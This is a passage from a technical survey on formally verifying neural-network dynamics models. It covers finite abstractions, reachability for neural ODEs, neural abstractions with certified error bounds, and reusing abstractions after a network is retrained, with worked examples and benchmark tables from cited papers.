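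Zou's procedure also applies ε in the wrong direction. If the network's output lies between a and b, the car's lies between a − ε and b + ε, so each enclosure has to grow. The procedure shrinks it to the range from a + ε to b − ε, which can delete real transitions. It also makes the mistake of evaluating the network only at two opposite corners of each cell and taking the range between the results. The tent network maps both ends of M to 0.4, so this method would give the single point 0.4 instead of [0.4, 0.6].

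Repeated passes make matters worse, because each adds a new error and can magnify the earlier ones. Treating the coordinates separately and using Zou's own figures, five passes can turn an error of 0.0072 into

0.0072 × (1 + 1.58 + 1.58² + 1.58³ + 1.58⁴) ≈ 0.11

which is slightly more than a cell width. The experiment shows that ROCS can work with a learned model and produce a controller that completes the task in simulation, but the controller has no formal guarantee.

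Widening the enclosures and computing them with a verifier would correct the two mistakes, but δ would still be large. Under Zou's assumptions, the network weakens the guarantee, because if A is known, the nearest sample alone determines the car's next state to within Aδ, which is less than ε. Sağlam and colleagues use samples directly in this way. A network would help if one could show that its error changes slowly from state to state, but showing this for an unknown system requires further assumptions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes the same difficulty more generally, in that the conditions linking a system to its abstraction contain the unknown dynamics.

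### An invariant set for predictive control

A lookup table keeps the system safe but does not necessarily control it well. Model predictive control computes the best sequence of inputs over the next few steps, applies the first input, and repeats the calculation. However, a plan that is good for five steps can lead to a state from which no safe plan exists. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, prevent this by requiring the next state to lie in a control invariant set, like the one computed for the pendulum with a motor, so that the next calculation always has a solution.

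Their neural dynamics model has two hidden layers, with 8 and 4 ReLU neurons, and describes a car that must stay in its lane at 6 m/s. The two state variables are the sideways positions of the rear axle and, approximately, the front of the car. The input is the steering angle, up to 5° in either direction.

They compute the set with the "stay safe" rule, starting from large boxes and splitting only those that fail. A quick interval calculation over all steering angles first discards boxes that cannot reach the current set. For each remaining box, they use a mixed-integer program, rather than a list of angles to try, to find one angle that moves the whole box into the current set. The program includes interval propagation as constraints. Its unknowns are the angle and the lower and upper limits of each neuron, which depend on the angle. Three binary variables per neuron record whether it is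 off, on or undecided.

With 1,024 cells, the computation ended after 27 rounds. It called the solver 5,478 times at 0.0765 seconds per call, or about seven minutes in total. Halving the cell width gave a larger set but took 48 rounds. With a steering limit of 20°, the whole safe box was invariant. The predictive controller then planned five steps ahead in 0.0074 seconds on average, well within the car's time step of 0.1 seconds.

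Li and colleagues acknowledge that interval propagation can make their method miss an angle that would work. They plan to try polytopes, which capture dependencies between neurons. Their guarantee covers only the network, which they trained on a million points from a standard vehicle model. They measured an error below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ but did not prove a bound on it or include it in the reachable set. If this figure is the squared error used in training, the predicted state can be off by 1.1 centimetres, about a quarter of a cell.

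### Networks that compress the graph

In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) instead use networks to handle an existing finite abstraction whose graph is too large for the computer's memory. For a car with five state variables, the graph has 31 million cell-input pairs and takes up 364 GB, while their machine had 100 GB of memory.

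They train a network to predict the centre and the size of the successor box for each pair. They then check every pair, find the largest errors in the centre and the size, and enlarge all predicted boxes by the sum of the two. The corrected network includes every transition of the original graph. Zou attempted the same kind of correction, but here the network has finitely many possible inputs, so checking them all gives a true maximum.

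A second network predicts predecessors in the same way. To solve a reachability game, the algorithm uses this second network to find candidate cells that might lead to the newest winning cells, then uses the first network to check that all of each candidate's successors are winning. The algorithm does not need to hold the full graph in memory at any point.

The two networks together take up 488 kB for every system tested. For the five-variable car, this is about 750,000 times smaller than the graph, and the average reduction over six systems was a factor of 131,000. But one large error anywhere enlarges every box, so the corrected networks had between 42% and 71% more forward transitions than the original graphs. As in the six-cell game, the extra transitions can leave the controller with fewer winning moves.

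Majumdar and colleagues therefore tried a variant that predicts the corner cells of each successor box and stores the correct transitions separately wherever the prediction misses some. It added only 3% more forward transitions on average, and less than 0.01% for the five-variable car. It needed more memory, but the 33 MB it used for that car was still 11,000 times less than the graph needs. Preparing the networks for the car took 50 hours with the first method and 57 with the second, and synthesis took another four to five hours.

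They also compress the finished controller. For the five-variable car on a finer grid, a 1.5 MB network replaces a 47 GB lookup table. The network chooses an unsuitable input in 0.45% of the winning cells, so a small table supplies the correct inputs for those cells. The compressed controller is exactly as reliable as the original. In these tests, the original graphs came from sampled runs and were correct only with a stated confidence, so the same limit applies to the controllers.

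## Neural ODEs: abstractions in continuous time

Most of the networks so far predict the state one time step later. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, instead uses a network r to give the state's rate of change:

dx/dt = r(x)

Integrating this equation from the current state gives the state at any later time, so the model has no built-in time step and can learn from data recorded at irregular intervals. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of neural ODEs. Some replace a stack of layers inside a larger network, such as an image classifier, and only their final state matters. Others describe how a system changes over time, and only these are dynamics models.

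The tent network f gives a small example:

dx/dt = f(x) − x

The rate is 0.2x for x up to 0.5 and 1.2 − 2.2x above that. It is zero at x = 0 and x = 6/11 (about 0.545). Every run that starts above 0 approaches 6/11.

### Sampling time

One way to get a finite graph is to choose a time step h and look at the state only at times 0, h, 2h and so on. The flow, which maps each state to the state h later, then replaces the network f in x′ = f(x), and the edge rule and the soundness proof stay the same. Majumdar and colleagues use this construction to define the graphs they compress. The new task is to enclose the flow, which usually has no formula.

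Validated integration does this in two stages. The first finds a box B that no run from the cell C leaves during the step. We guess B and check that

C + [0, h] · r(B) ⊆ B

This means that moving from any state in C at any rate that occurs in B, for any time up to h, never leaves B. A network verifier supplies the bounds on r(B). In the second stage, the end states must lie in C + h · r(B).

For C = [1/6, 1/3] and h = 0.5, we guess B = [1/6, 0.4]. The rate on B is between 0.033 and 0.08, so no run rises by more than 0.04. This gives an upper bound of 0.373 on the state, which is inside B, so the guess was valid. The end states lie between 0.183 and 0.373, and their exact range is 0.184 to 0.368.

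Just as interval propagation ignored the dependence between the two neurons, this calculation ignores that the rate depends on the starting state. Taylor models track this dependence by writing the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remainder. *TERA* (2026), an open-source tool, uses Taylor models for continuous, hybrid and stochastic systems, and support for neural controllers is a future goal.

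*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines them with linear bound propagation. It writes the state as c + Az + e, where z identifies the starting state and e lies in a small box. CROWN then bounds the network from above and below by linear functions with the same slopes. The result is again a linear function of z plus a small box, so the dependence on z is not lost.

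### A solver's output is not the solution

An ordinary numerical solver also works in steps, and a network verifier can bound those steps directly. Euler's method, the simplest solver, replaces x by x + h · r(x) at each step. The discrete-time model xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 · NN(xₜ) has this form, with h = 0.1 and r = NN.

In the example, an Euler step with h = 1 gives x + f(x) − x = f(x), which is the tent network itself. All the earlier enclosures for the tent are therefore sound for the output of a solver that takes this step, but not for the true solutions of the neural ODE. With six cells of width 1/6, the Euler step sends the last cell, [5/6, 1], to [0, 0.2], which overlaps cells 1 and 2. The true solutions from that cell are in cell 4 after one time unit, between 0.577 and 0.596. The graph built from the Euler step lacks the transition from cell 6 to cell 4, even though the verifier's bounds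 on that step are correct.

The solver's steps become usable once we add a proven bound on their error. If K is the Lipschitz constant of r, and the rate never exceeds G in size during a step of length h, one Euler step is off by at most KGh²/2. In the example, K = 2.2 and G = 1, so the bound is 1.1 for h = 1, which is useless, but 0.011 for h = 0.1. Widening each enclosure by the bound makes the graph sound for the neural ODE. In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) prove a bound on the error between a neural ODE and its one-step Euler version, so a property verified for one can carry over to the other.

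If the deployed software always uses the same solver, the solver's output may be the right thing to verify. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* designs a solver for this purpose. Its step sizes vary but come from a discrete set, so a graph can represent the possible sequences of steps, and the verifier propagates bounds through that graph.

### Between the samples

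Even with exact enclosures, a sampled graph omits what happens between samples, just as the multi-step edges for the taxiing aircraft skipped the intermediate steps. In the six-cell example with h = 1, the last cell's only edge goes to cell 4, but a run must cross cell 5 to get there.

The box B from the first stage closes this gap because it covers the whole step. A cell counts as bad if its B intersects the unsafe set. *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems* (2009) instead suggests solving a stricter version of the task, for example by enlarging every obstacle by Gh/2. This is enough because the state is never farther than that from the nearest sampled state.

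The time step is hard to choose. A short step brings back the self-loops of the discrete-time graphs. Janssens, Banse and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control*, note that a long step can leave a controller too little flexibility to complete its task. They let the step length vary within one graph.

### Edges from the faces of cells

The second way to build a graph needs no integration. Runs are continuous, so they can leave a cell only through its boundary. Suppose cells C and D share a face on which x₁ is constant, and D is on the side where x₁ is larger. If a verifier proves that the rate of x₁ is at most zero on the whole face, no run crosses from C to D, so the graph needs no such edge. If the rate is at least zero on the whole face, the graph needs no edge from D to C. If the verifier can prove neither, both edges stay.

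In the example each face is a single point, so one evaluation of the network settles it. These are the results for the cells L₁ = [0, 1/6), L₂ = [1/6, 1/3), M and R:

| Border | Rate | Edge ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | L₁ to "out" |
| 1/6 | 0.033 | L₂ to L₁ |
| 1/3 | 0.067 | M to L₂ |
| 2/3 | −0.267 | M to R |
| 1 | −1 | R to "out" |

M has no edge to another cell, so it is an invariant set. The proof uses the rates at only two points, 1/3 and 2/3. M is therefore also invariant for any real system whose rate is similarly well-behaved and differs from the network's by less than 1/15 at those points, however inaccurate the network is elsewhere.

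With n state variables, a face has n − 1 free variables, one fewer than the cell, and the verifier only has to find the sign of one output. A cell has at most 2n neighbours across its faces, whereas the number of successors in a sampled graph can grow exponentially with n. The number of cells still grows exponentially with n in both the continuous-time and sampled abstractions.

A run can also pass exactly through a corner, from one cell to its diagonal neighbour. The face edges then contain a path between these two cells through another cell that touches the corner, which is enough for a safety proof. To prove claims about the order in which runs visit cells, we can add edges between diagonal neighbours.

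Face edges create spurious paths of their own. Consider the rotation

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁

and a face at x₁ = 1 on which x₂ runs from −1 to 1. Runs cross its lower half to the right and its upper half to the left. The graph therefore has edges in both directions, and a path can switch between the two cells forever, which no run does. Cutting the cells at x₂ = 0 removes this path. *Timed Game Abstraction of Control Systems* (2010) builds the remedy into the partition, by requiring that runs cross each dividing surface in one direction and allowing only control inputs that respect this.

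### Proving that runs leave a cell

The edges of the face graph represent crossings rather than time steps, so short time steps do not create self-loops. But a run may stay in a cell forever, as runs in M do. Each cell therefore needs a "stays forever" loop unless we can prove that every run leaves it.

On L₂ the rate is at least 0.2 × 1/6 = 1/30. The cell is 1/6 wide, so every run leaves within 5 time units and we can drop the loop. Dropping it loses nothing, unlike in discrete time, because the face graph does not record the number of steps. We can also drop the loop on R, where the rate is at most −4/15 and every run leaves within 1.25 time units. L₁ must keep its loop because the run from 0 never moves.

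The finished graph has five edges: L₁ to itself and to L₂, L₂ to M, M to itself, and R to M. It proves that every run starting at 1/6 or above reaches M and stays there. With several state variables, the same argument works for a cell if at least one network output keeps the same sign and stays away from zero throughout the cell.

*Combinatorial Abstractions of Dynamical Systems* (2013) also assigns each cell the least and greatest time needed to cross it, or infinity if the cell is invariant. The rate on L₂ is between 1/30 and 1/15, so a run entering from L₁ takes between 2.5 and 5 time units. The actual time is about 3.5.

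### Neural abstractions

A neural abstraction uses a network in the opposite role. The equations dx/dt = g(x) are known but hard to analyse, and a network N stands in for them. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, in *Neural Abstractions* (2022), require a proven error bound ε over the whole domain:

‖g(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

Every run of the known system is then also a run of

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

because d can equal the difference g(x) − N(x) at each moment. If this second system is safe for every such d, so is the first. The known equations may also contain a bounded disturbance, whose size then has to fit within ε as well.

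A learner trains N on sampled states. A certifier, the solver dReal, then searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and continues training. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds.

With ReLU activations, the result is a hybrid automaton, a graph in which each node, or mode, has its own continuous dynamics. Each activation region has one mode, in which the state's rate of change is an affine function of the state plus the disturbance d. A transition joins two modes if trajectories cross a face shared by their regions. In practice, Abate and colleagues add a transition wherever two regions share at least a corner, which is faster to compute and still sound. The tool SpaceEx then computes the reachable states.

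A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes but infinitely many states, so it is not a finite abstraction. The face rule can turn it into one if the rule accounts for the error. In that case, the rule removes an edge only if N's rate across the face points the other way by at least ε.

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, an established tool that applies Taylor models to the equations themselves:

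| Model | Modes | Neural abstraction, seconds | Flow*, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 29 | 219 | 62 |
| Exponential | 12 | 308 | failed after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 6 | 49 | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 12 | 19 | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 32 | 59 | no result |

The last three models contain roots, such as √x, whose slope is infinite at 0, so Flow*, which needs derivatives, cannot handle these models. Flow* was much faster on the two models that both tools verified. The abstractions have at most three state variables. They must be small because tools for hybrid automata can rarely handle more than about a hundred modes. The oscillator network, with 248 activation regions, would be too large.

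### Constant, affine or smooth pieces

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) presents two alternatives to ReLU. Step functions in the last hidden layer make the rate constant in each mode, which simplifies the reachability computation. Sigmoid functions give a single smooth mode, which Flow* can analyse.

The table shows averages over ten runs. The error is the sum of the bounds for all state variables, and the reachable sets cover one second.

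| Model and type of network | Error bound | Modes | Total seconds | Seconds for the reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2, constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 | 16 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2, ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 86 | 4.4 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2, sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 368 | 266 |
| Water tank with 4 variables, constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 232 | 16 |
| Water tank with 4 variables, ReLU | 0.80 | 8 | 21 | 0.1 |
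| Water tank with 4 variables, sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 133 | 30 |
| Trained neural ODE, constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 | 1.6 |
| Trained neural ODE, ReLU | 0.20 | 6 | 18 | 0.04 |
| Trained neural ODE, sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 127 | 77 |

Sigmoid networks were the most precise, or tied for it, and needed the fewest neurons, but their reachable sets took the longest to compute. Piecewise-constant networks were fast only on the simplest models. Their training cannot use gradients, because a step function is flat almost everywhere, and it worked poorly on the four-variable tank. Each of that tank's four rates varies over a range of width 1, so always predicting the middle of each range would give a total error of 2.0, less than the trained networks' 2.57. ReLU networks were the best compromise, and the only type that Edwards and colleagues used on a six-variable tank, where the whole process took seven minutes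 on average.

In the last model of the table, the "known equations" are a learned network. It has two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh neurons, so it has no activation regions. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse it directly. Replacing it with a five-neuron ReLU network plus an error bound cut the total time to 18 seconds. This use is the closest to abstracting a learned dynamics model.

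### Faster certification

Proving the error bound took most of the time spent building the first neural abstractions. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* speeds up the proof by approximating g with a linear function in each box of the domain. A network verifier then only has to compare N with that linear function plus an interval for the remainder. The method splits a box if the remainder is larger than ε, or if the verifier returns a counterexample that is not a counterexample for the true g. It treats each output separately, so linear outputs need no splitting.

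For the steam governor, certification took 0.18 seconds with the new method and 39 seconds with dReal. On ten models with larger networks (three layers of 64 neurons), dReal timed out after an hour on eight, while the new method certified all ten within 95 seconds each, including a spacecraft model with seven state variables. If the bound fails somewhere, the method reports the part of the domain where it holds.

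These times cover certification only. A network with 192 neurons can have far more activation regions than SpaceEx can handle, so the number of modes becomes the main obstacle.

The method can also prove a bound on how much two networks differ. A network with five layers of 1,024 neurons had learned the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, and a smaller network with 128 neurons per layer approximated it with 98.4% fewer parameters. Proving that the two never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. One could then build an abstraction from the smaller network and allow for the error.

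### Reachability tools for neural ODEs

Other tools enclose the runs of a neural ODE directly. The first method, in *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020), and its successor GoTube give bounds that hold only with a chosen confidence, so a graph built from them would not be sound. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built NNVODE, which encloses the runs with certainty. For nonlinear models it uses zonotopes from the reachability library CORA. They compared it with other tools, allowing two hours per computation:

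| Model | State variables | Time covered | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 10 s | timed out | 106 s | 59 s | 47 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 10 s | timed out | 140 s | 28 s | 7.5 s |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 2 s | timed out | 3,066 s | 36 s | 835 s |

Experts did not tune the tools' settings, so small differences mean little. However, systems with extra state variables take much longer to analyse. Adding two to a damped oscillator raised NNVODE's time from 34 to 441 seconds. Learned dynamics can also be harder to analyse than the original equations. For a car with adaptive cruise control, the original model took 15 seconds, a linear neural ODE 0.9 seconds and a nonlinear one 999 seconds.

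Mixed monotonicity takes less computation. With one state variable, trajectories cannot cross, so those starting at the two ends of an interval enclose all those starting between them. With several variables, the method follows the lower and upper corners of a box. For each coordinate of a corner, it uses bounds on the network's derivatives to set the other variables to whichever ends of their ranges push that coordinate outward the most. One simulation with twice as many variables then gives the whole box.

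*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) reports that its method took 0.66 seconds on the spiral with a one-second horizon, compared with 19.6 seconds for CORA and 17.3 for NNV 2.0, which now includes NNVODE. On the five-variable attractor with a two-second horizon, the times were 0.83, 13.2 and 12.0 seconds, respectively. The method's boxes are looser. In a later comparison on the spiral, they were about four times as wide as the other tools' sets. The simulation uses an ordinary numerical solver, so a strict proof would also need a bound on the solver's error.

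That later comparison comes from *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which builds a verifier around the method. The verifier splits the set of starting states until every piece passes, and it verified models with two to twelve variables. For the twelve-variable cart-pole, always cutting the longest side took 1,019 pieces and 2.7 minutes. Choosing the cut by multiplying each side's length by the network's sensitivity to that variable, much like α,β-CROWN's rule, reduced this to 32 pieces and 56 seconds. TNODEV checks the state only at the final time, so its result does not cover earlier times.

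All these tools start from one given set of states and discard their pieces afterward. None of the ten tools and techniques in TNODEV's survey builds a graph of cells over the whole domain, and no one appears to have published a full finite abstraction of a neural ODE built with these tools.

Such a graph looks feasible for two variables. If every cell took as long as the spiral's starting set, 10,000 cells would take less than two hours with mixed monotonicity and about 55 hours with CORA. The face rule would replace these integrations with sign checks on about 20,000 line segments. For the twelve-variable cart-pole, ten divisions per variable would give a trillion cells, which is too many for either approach.

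## A retrained network: reusing the old abstraction

When new data arrive, engineers often fine-tune a network, which means training it further from its current weights. The verifier computed every edge of the abstraction for the old weights, so the graph may be unsound for the new network, even if the two networks behave almost identically. Rebuilding the graph can take thousands of hours of computation, as building the two-step graph for the taxiing aircraft did.

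### The widening rule

Let f be the old network and g the new one, and suppose that on a cell C their outputs differ by at most d in every coordinate:

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ d for every x in C

For every x in C, f(x) lies in the old enclosure E(C), so g(x) lies within d of it. Widening E(C) by d on each side therefore gives a sound enclosure for g on C. If the widened box touches only cells to which C already has edges, the old edges are still sufficient, though some may have become spurious. If the box touches a new cell, we can either add an edge to that cell or compute a new enclosure for g on C.

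The same widening covers the error between a network and the real system. When comparing the old and retrained networks, though, both functions are known, so a verifier can prove the bound d. The rule also requires the old enclosures, because the edges alone don't show how close an enclosure came to the next cell.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the tent network to

g(x) = 1.25 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.5)

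The difference g(x) − f(x) is 0.05p − 0.1q. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.025 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so d = 0.025.

| Cell | Old enclosure | Widened enclosure | New node touched | Fresh linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | [0, 0.4] | [−0.025, 0.425] | out | [0, 0.417] |
| M | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.375, 0.625] | none | not needed |
| R | [0, 0.4] | [−0.025, 0.425] | out | [0, 0.417] |

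The widened enclosure of M is still inside M, so M is invariant for the new network too, and we can prove this without a new query on g. L and R now seem to leave the domain, so we have to recheck them. Since q is inactive throughout L and active throughout R, fresh linear bounds are exact there and remove both false edges. The new graph has the same five edges as the old one.

A signed bound on the difference would have made the recheck unnecessary. The difference is never negative, so only the upper ends of the enclosures need to move, and L and R each get the enclosure [0, 0.425].

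The controller that keeps the six-cell system out of cell 2 also remains valid. It can use u = 0 in cells 3 and 4 and u = 0.2 in cell 5. The old enclosure is [0.4, 0.6] for all three cells, and the widened one lies within cells 3 and 4.

### How many cells need a recheck

The saving depends on how d compares with the cell width w. On the 30-cell grid, w is 0.033, only slightly more than d. Widening every enclosure by 0.025 on both sides makes 24 of the 30 cells touch a new node. Using the signed bound reduces this to 18, and using a separate signed bound for each cell reduces it to 12. All 12 gain an edge when we recompute them.

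For small d, each end of an enclosure has a chance of about d/w of crossing a cell border. With n state variables, the share of cells to recheck is therefore roughly

1 − (1 − 2d/w)ⁿ

If d is a twentieth of the cell width, this is 10% for one variable, 27% for three and 47% for six.

A proof can remain valid even if many edges change. On the 30-cell grid, M consists of ten cells, whose old enclosures all lie in [0.4, 0.6]. After widening, they lie in [0.375, 0.625], so M is still invariant and no cell needs a recheck to establish this. It is therefore worth testing the widened enclosures against the property before updating the graph.

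### Bounding the difference between two networks

Bounding each network separately and subtracting is a poor way to find d. On M, f lies in [0.4, 0.6] and g in [0.417, 0.625], so we can only conclude that g − f is between −0.183 and 0.225. We also don't need d once we have bounded g, because those bounds are already the new enclosure.

Differential verification bounds the difference directly. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, pair each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and follow the difference between them from layer to layer. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the neuron feeding it changes from s to s′, then

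w′s′ − ws = w′(s′ − s) + (w′ − w)s

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so even an undecided pair of neurons adds no further difference.

In the tent network the hidden neurons are unchanged, so only the second term remains. Interval propagation on M then bounds the difference between 0 and 0.033, which is tight enough that the proof that M is invariant still holds.

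Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of a network with four hidden neurons to whole numbers. Bounding the original and rounded networks separately put the difference in their outputs between −25.76 and 22.93, while pairing their neurons gave −0.53 to 6.81 before any splitting. The researchers then cut the weights of 49 larger networks from 32 to 16 bits. Their tool proved 745 of 842 bounds on the difference. Two ordinary verifiers were given both networks joined into one, and the better one proved 413. Neither could even prove that a network equals itself because, as with ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), the errors in the two copies do not cancel.

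The bounds in these tests are too loose for a fine graph. For the ACAS Xu networks, the limit was 0.05 on outputs that span a range of 1, which would be five cells on a grid with 100 divisions. The true differences may be much smaller. A successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses tighter convex approximations of the difference.

A differential bound for a single cell takes about as much work as a fresh linear bound on g. Widening therefore saves time only if one differential query covers many cells, or if the old enclosures came from long complete queries. Widening suits two kinds of model from the handwriting work. The extreme learning machines have fixed hidden weights, so the difference between two versions is a small network with the same hidden neurons, which an ordinary verifier can bound over a large region at once. In the models made of local networks, retraining one network affects only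 the cells that overlap its region.

### Reusing the verifier's work

If a cell does need a new query, the verifier can still reuse parts of the old proof. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with templates. A template is a box of values at a hidden layer from which the remaining layers provably give an acceptable output. The paper's tool, FANC, adjusts the old templates slightly and checks them once on the new network. For each input region, it then computes bounds up to the template's layer. If the bounds fit inside a valid template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, FANC continues computing bounds through to the output.

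In tests on image classifiers, FANC verified networks with rounded weights up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median of 1.55, and networks with pruned weights (some set to zero) up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48. These figures exclude the time to create the templates. With that time included, verifying the original and one rounded version together was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as without FANC.

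Templates help most when many regions need the same conclusion, as they do in an abstraction. For example, a proof that M is invariant on the 30-cell grid could use the same templates for "the next state is in M" in all ten of M's cells.

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse the splits from branch and bound. Their tool, IVAN, starts from the old proof's final cases and splits further only where the new bounds fail to prove the property. It also drops old splits that barely improved the bounds.

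On M, a complete verifier that uses slope 0 or 1 needs three bounds for the old network. The first fails, so the verifier then bounds the cases with q off and q on. For the new network, IVAN's method would go directly to these two cases, both of which give [0.417, 0.625]. Reusing splits is always sound if the new network has the same neurons, because "on" and "off" together cover every state.

| Networks | Speed-up with 16-bit weights | Speed-up with 8-bit weights |
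|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers | 1.9 to 4.4 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The gains came from hard queries. One fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while easy ones became slightly slower. In a graph with small cells, plain linear bounds settle most queries, so IVAN would help only with the few that need many splits. The ACAS Xu result is the most relevant to dynamics models because these networks have only five inputs and the verifier split the input box. But the ACAS Xu networks choose actions rather than predict states, and none of the three papers tests a dynamics model.

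Rounding and pruning also differ from fine-tuning, which can move all the weights in a common direction. Cheng and Yan (2020) studied fine-tuning in a vision system for an autonomous vehicle, but their method covers only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, according to Ugare and colleagues.

More recent work reuses results between queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out, and a logic solver uses them to skip parts of later searches. Unlike a list of splits, a recorded conflict may be false for a retrained network, so it would need a new proof. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that careless use of templates can slow verification. Its tool, FastCert, skips templates unlikely to help and was on average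 1.3 times as fast as an existing template method.

### Updating the graph in control

Control engineers have a similar problem when their estimate of a disturbance changes. *Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment* (Bai, Mallik and colleagues, 2019) considers systems with known equations plus a disturbance whose limit depends on the state and the input. For instance, a corridor might turn out to be more slippery for a robot than expected. This is close to the retraining problem, since g equals f plus a disturbance of size at most d.

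In continuous time, a run can pass through the changed region between two samples, so cells outside that region may also need recomputing. The algorithm starts with a list of the cells in the region and their neighbours. Whenever it finds a cell whose runs may enter the region during the step, it adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The final graph is identical to one built from scratch.

| | Quadrotor, 12 variables | Vehicle, 5 variables |
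|---|---|---|
| Share of cell-input pairs with a changed disturbance | 12.5% | 9% |
| Share recomputed | 18.75% | 14.4% |
| Seconds from scratch | 815 | 34.3 |
| Seconds with the update | 235 | 8.1 |

A simpler version recomputes everything within the greatest distance a run can travel in one step. It was easier to run in parallel and took only 155 seconds for the quadrotor, but for the vehicle it recomputed the whole graph.

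Bai and colleagues still solve the control game from scratch, which took 17 seconds for the quadrotor. They leave open how to ensure that the system is in a winning state when the controller changes. A vehicle that is already moving may be in a cell from which the new controller cannot guarantee success.

The widening rule allows a shortcut for "stay safe" games. If we keep all the old edges and only add new ones, the set of winning cells can only shrink, so the computation can start from the old winning set. Sağlam and colleagues use the opposite shortcut, because new data can only enlarge the winning set in their method. Replacing the old enclosures with new ones for g can both add and remove edges, so neither shortcut is generally valid.

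Of these methods, *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) comes closest to updating the graph of a learned dynamics model. It learns the unknown part of the dynamics with a statistical model, and recomputes a cell's transitions only when new data have reduced the model's variance enough. Skipping an update keeps the old, wider sets. If the old error bounds still hold, the only harm is that spurious transitions may remain.

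### Large updates and thin margins

Reuse saves time only while the two networks are similar. With 60% of one digit classifier's weights pruned, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as a fresh proof, but it was only 1.09 times as fast at 70% and slightly slower at 80%. In an abstraction, a large d makes each widened enclosure overlap many new cells, and almost all of them need a recheck.

Thin margins cause the same problem even with small updates. L and R needed a recheck because their enclosures ended exactly on the border of the domain, so any symmetric widening would have crossed it. For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old splits are sufficient if the size of the weight change is at most the proof's margin divided by the largest size of the last hidden layer's output. For M, the margin is 1/15 and the largest size is 0.687, so the limit is 0.097. The change from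 f to g has size √(0.05² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.112, which exceeds the limit, but the old splits still work because the changes to p and q partly cancel, which the condition does not account for.

Repeated updates use up the margin. If each one changes the output by at most 0.025, the enclosure of M can be widened twice but not three times, because 0.6 + 0.075 is more than 2/3. The failure at the third update may reflect the network's actual behavior. If every update changes the weights by the same amounts, they reach 1.35 and −2.7 after three updates, and the network then maps 0.5 to 0.675, which lies in R. But if later updates reverse the first, adding up the differences makes d larger than necessary. It is better to keep the network for which the enclosures were computed and compare each new version with it directly. Once the margin is gone, recomputing the bounds on the affected cells restores it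 as far as the new network allows.

Fewer of these methods work if the new network has a different architecture. Pairing neurons and reusing neuron splits both require the same neurons in both networks. The grid can still be reused, and so can the widening rule if a verifier can bound the difference between the two networks. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* proved such a bound for two Lorenz networks, but the proof took days. For a small model, bounding the new network on every cell is likely to be faster. If the new training data extend the domain, the added cells also need new queries, because the old graph has no enclosures for them.
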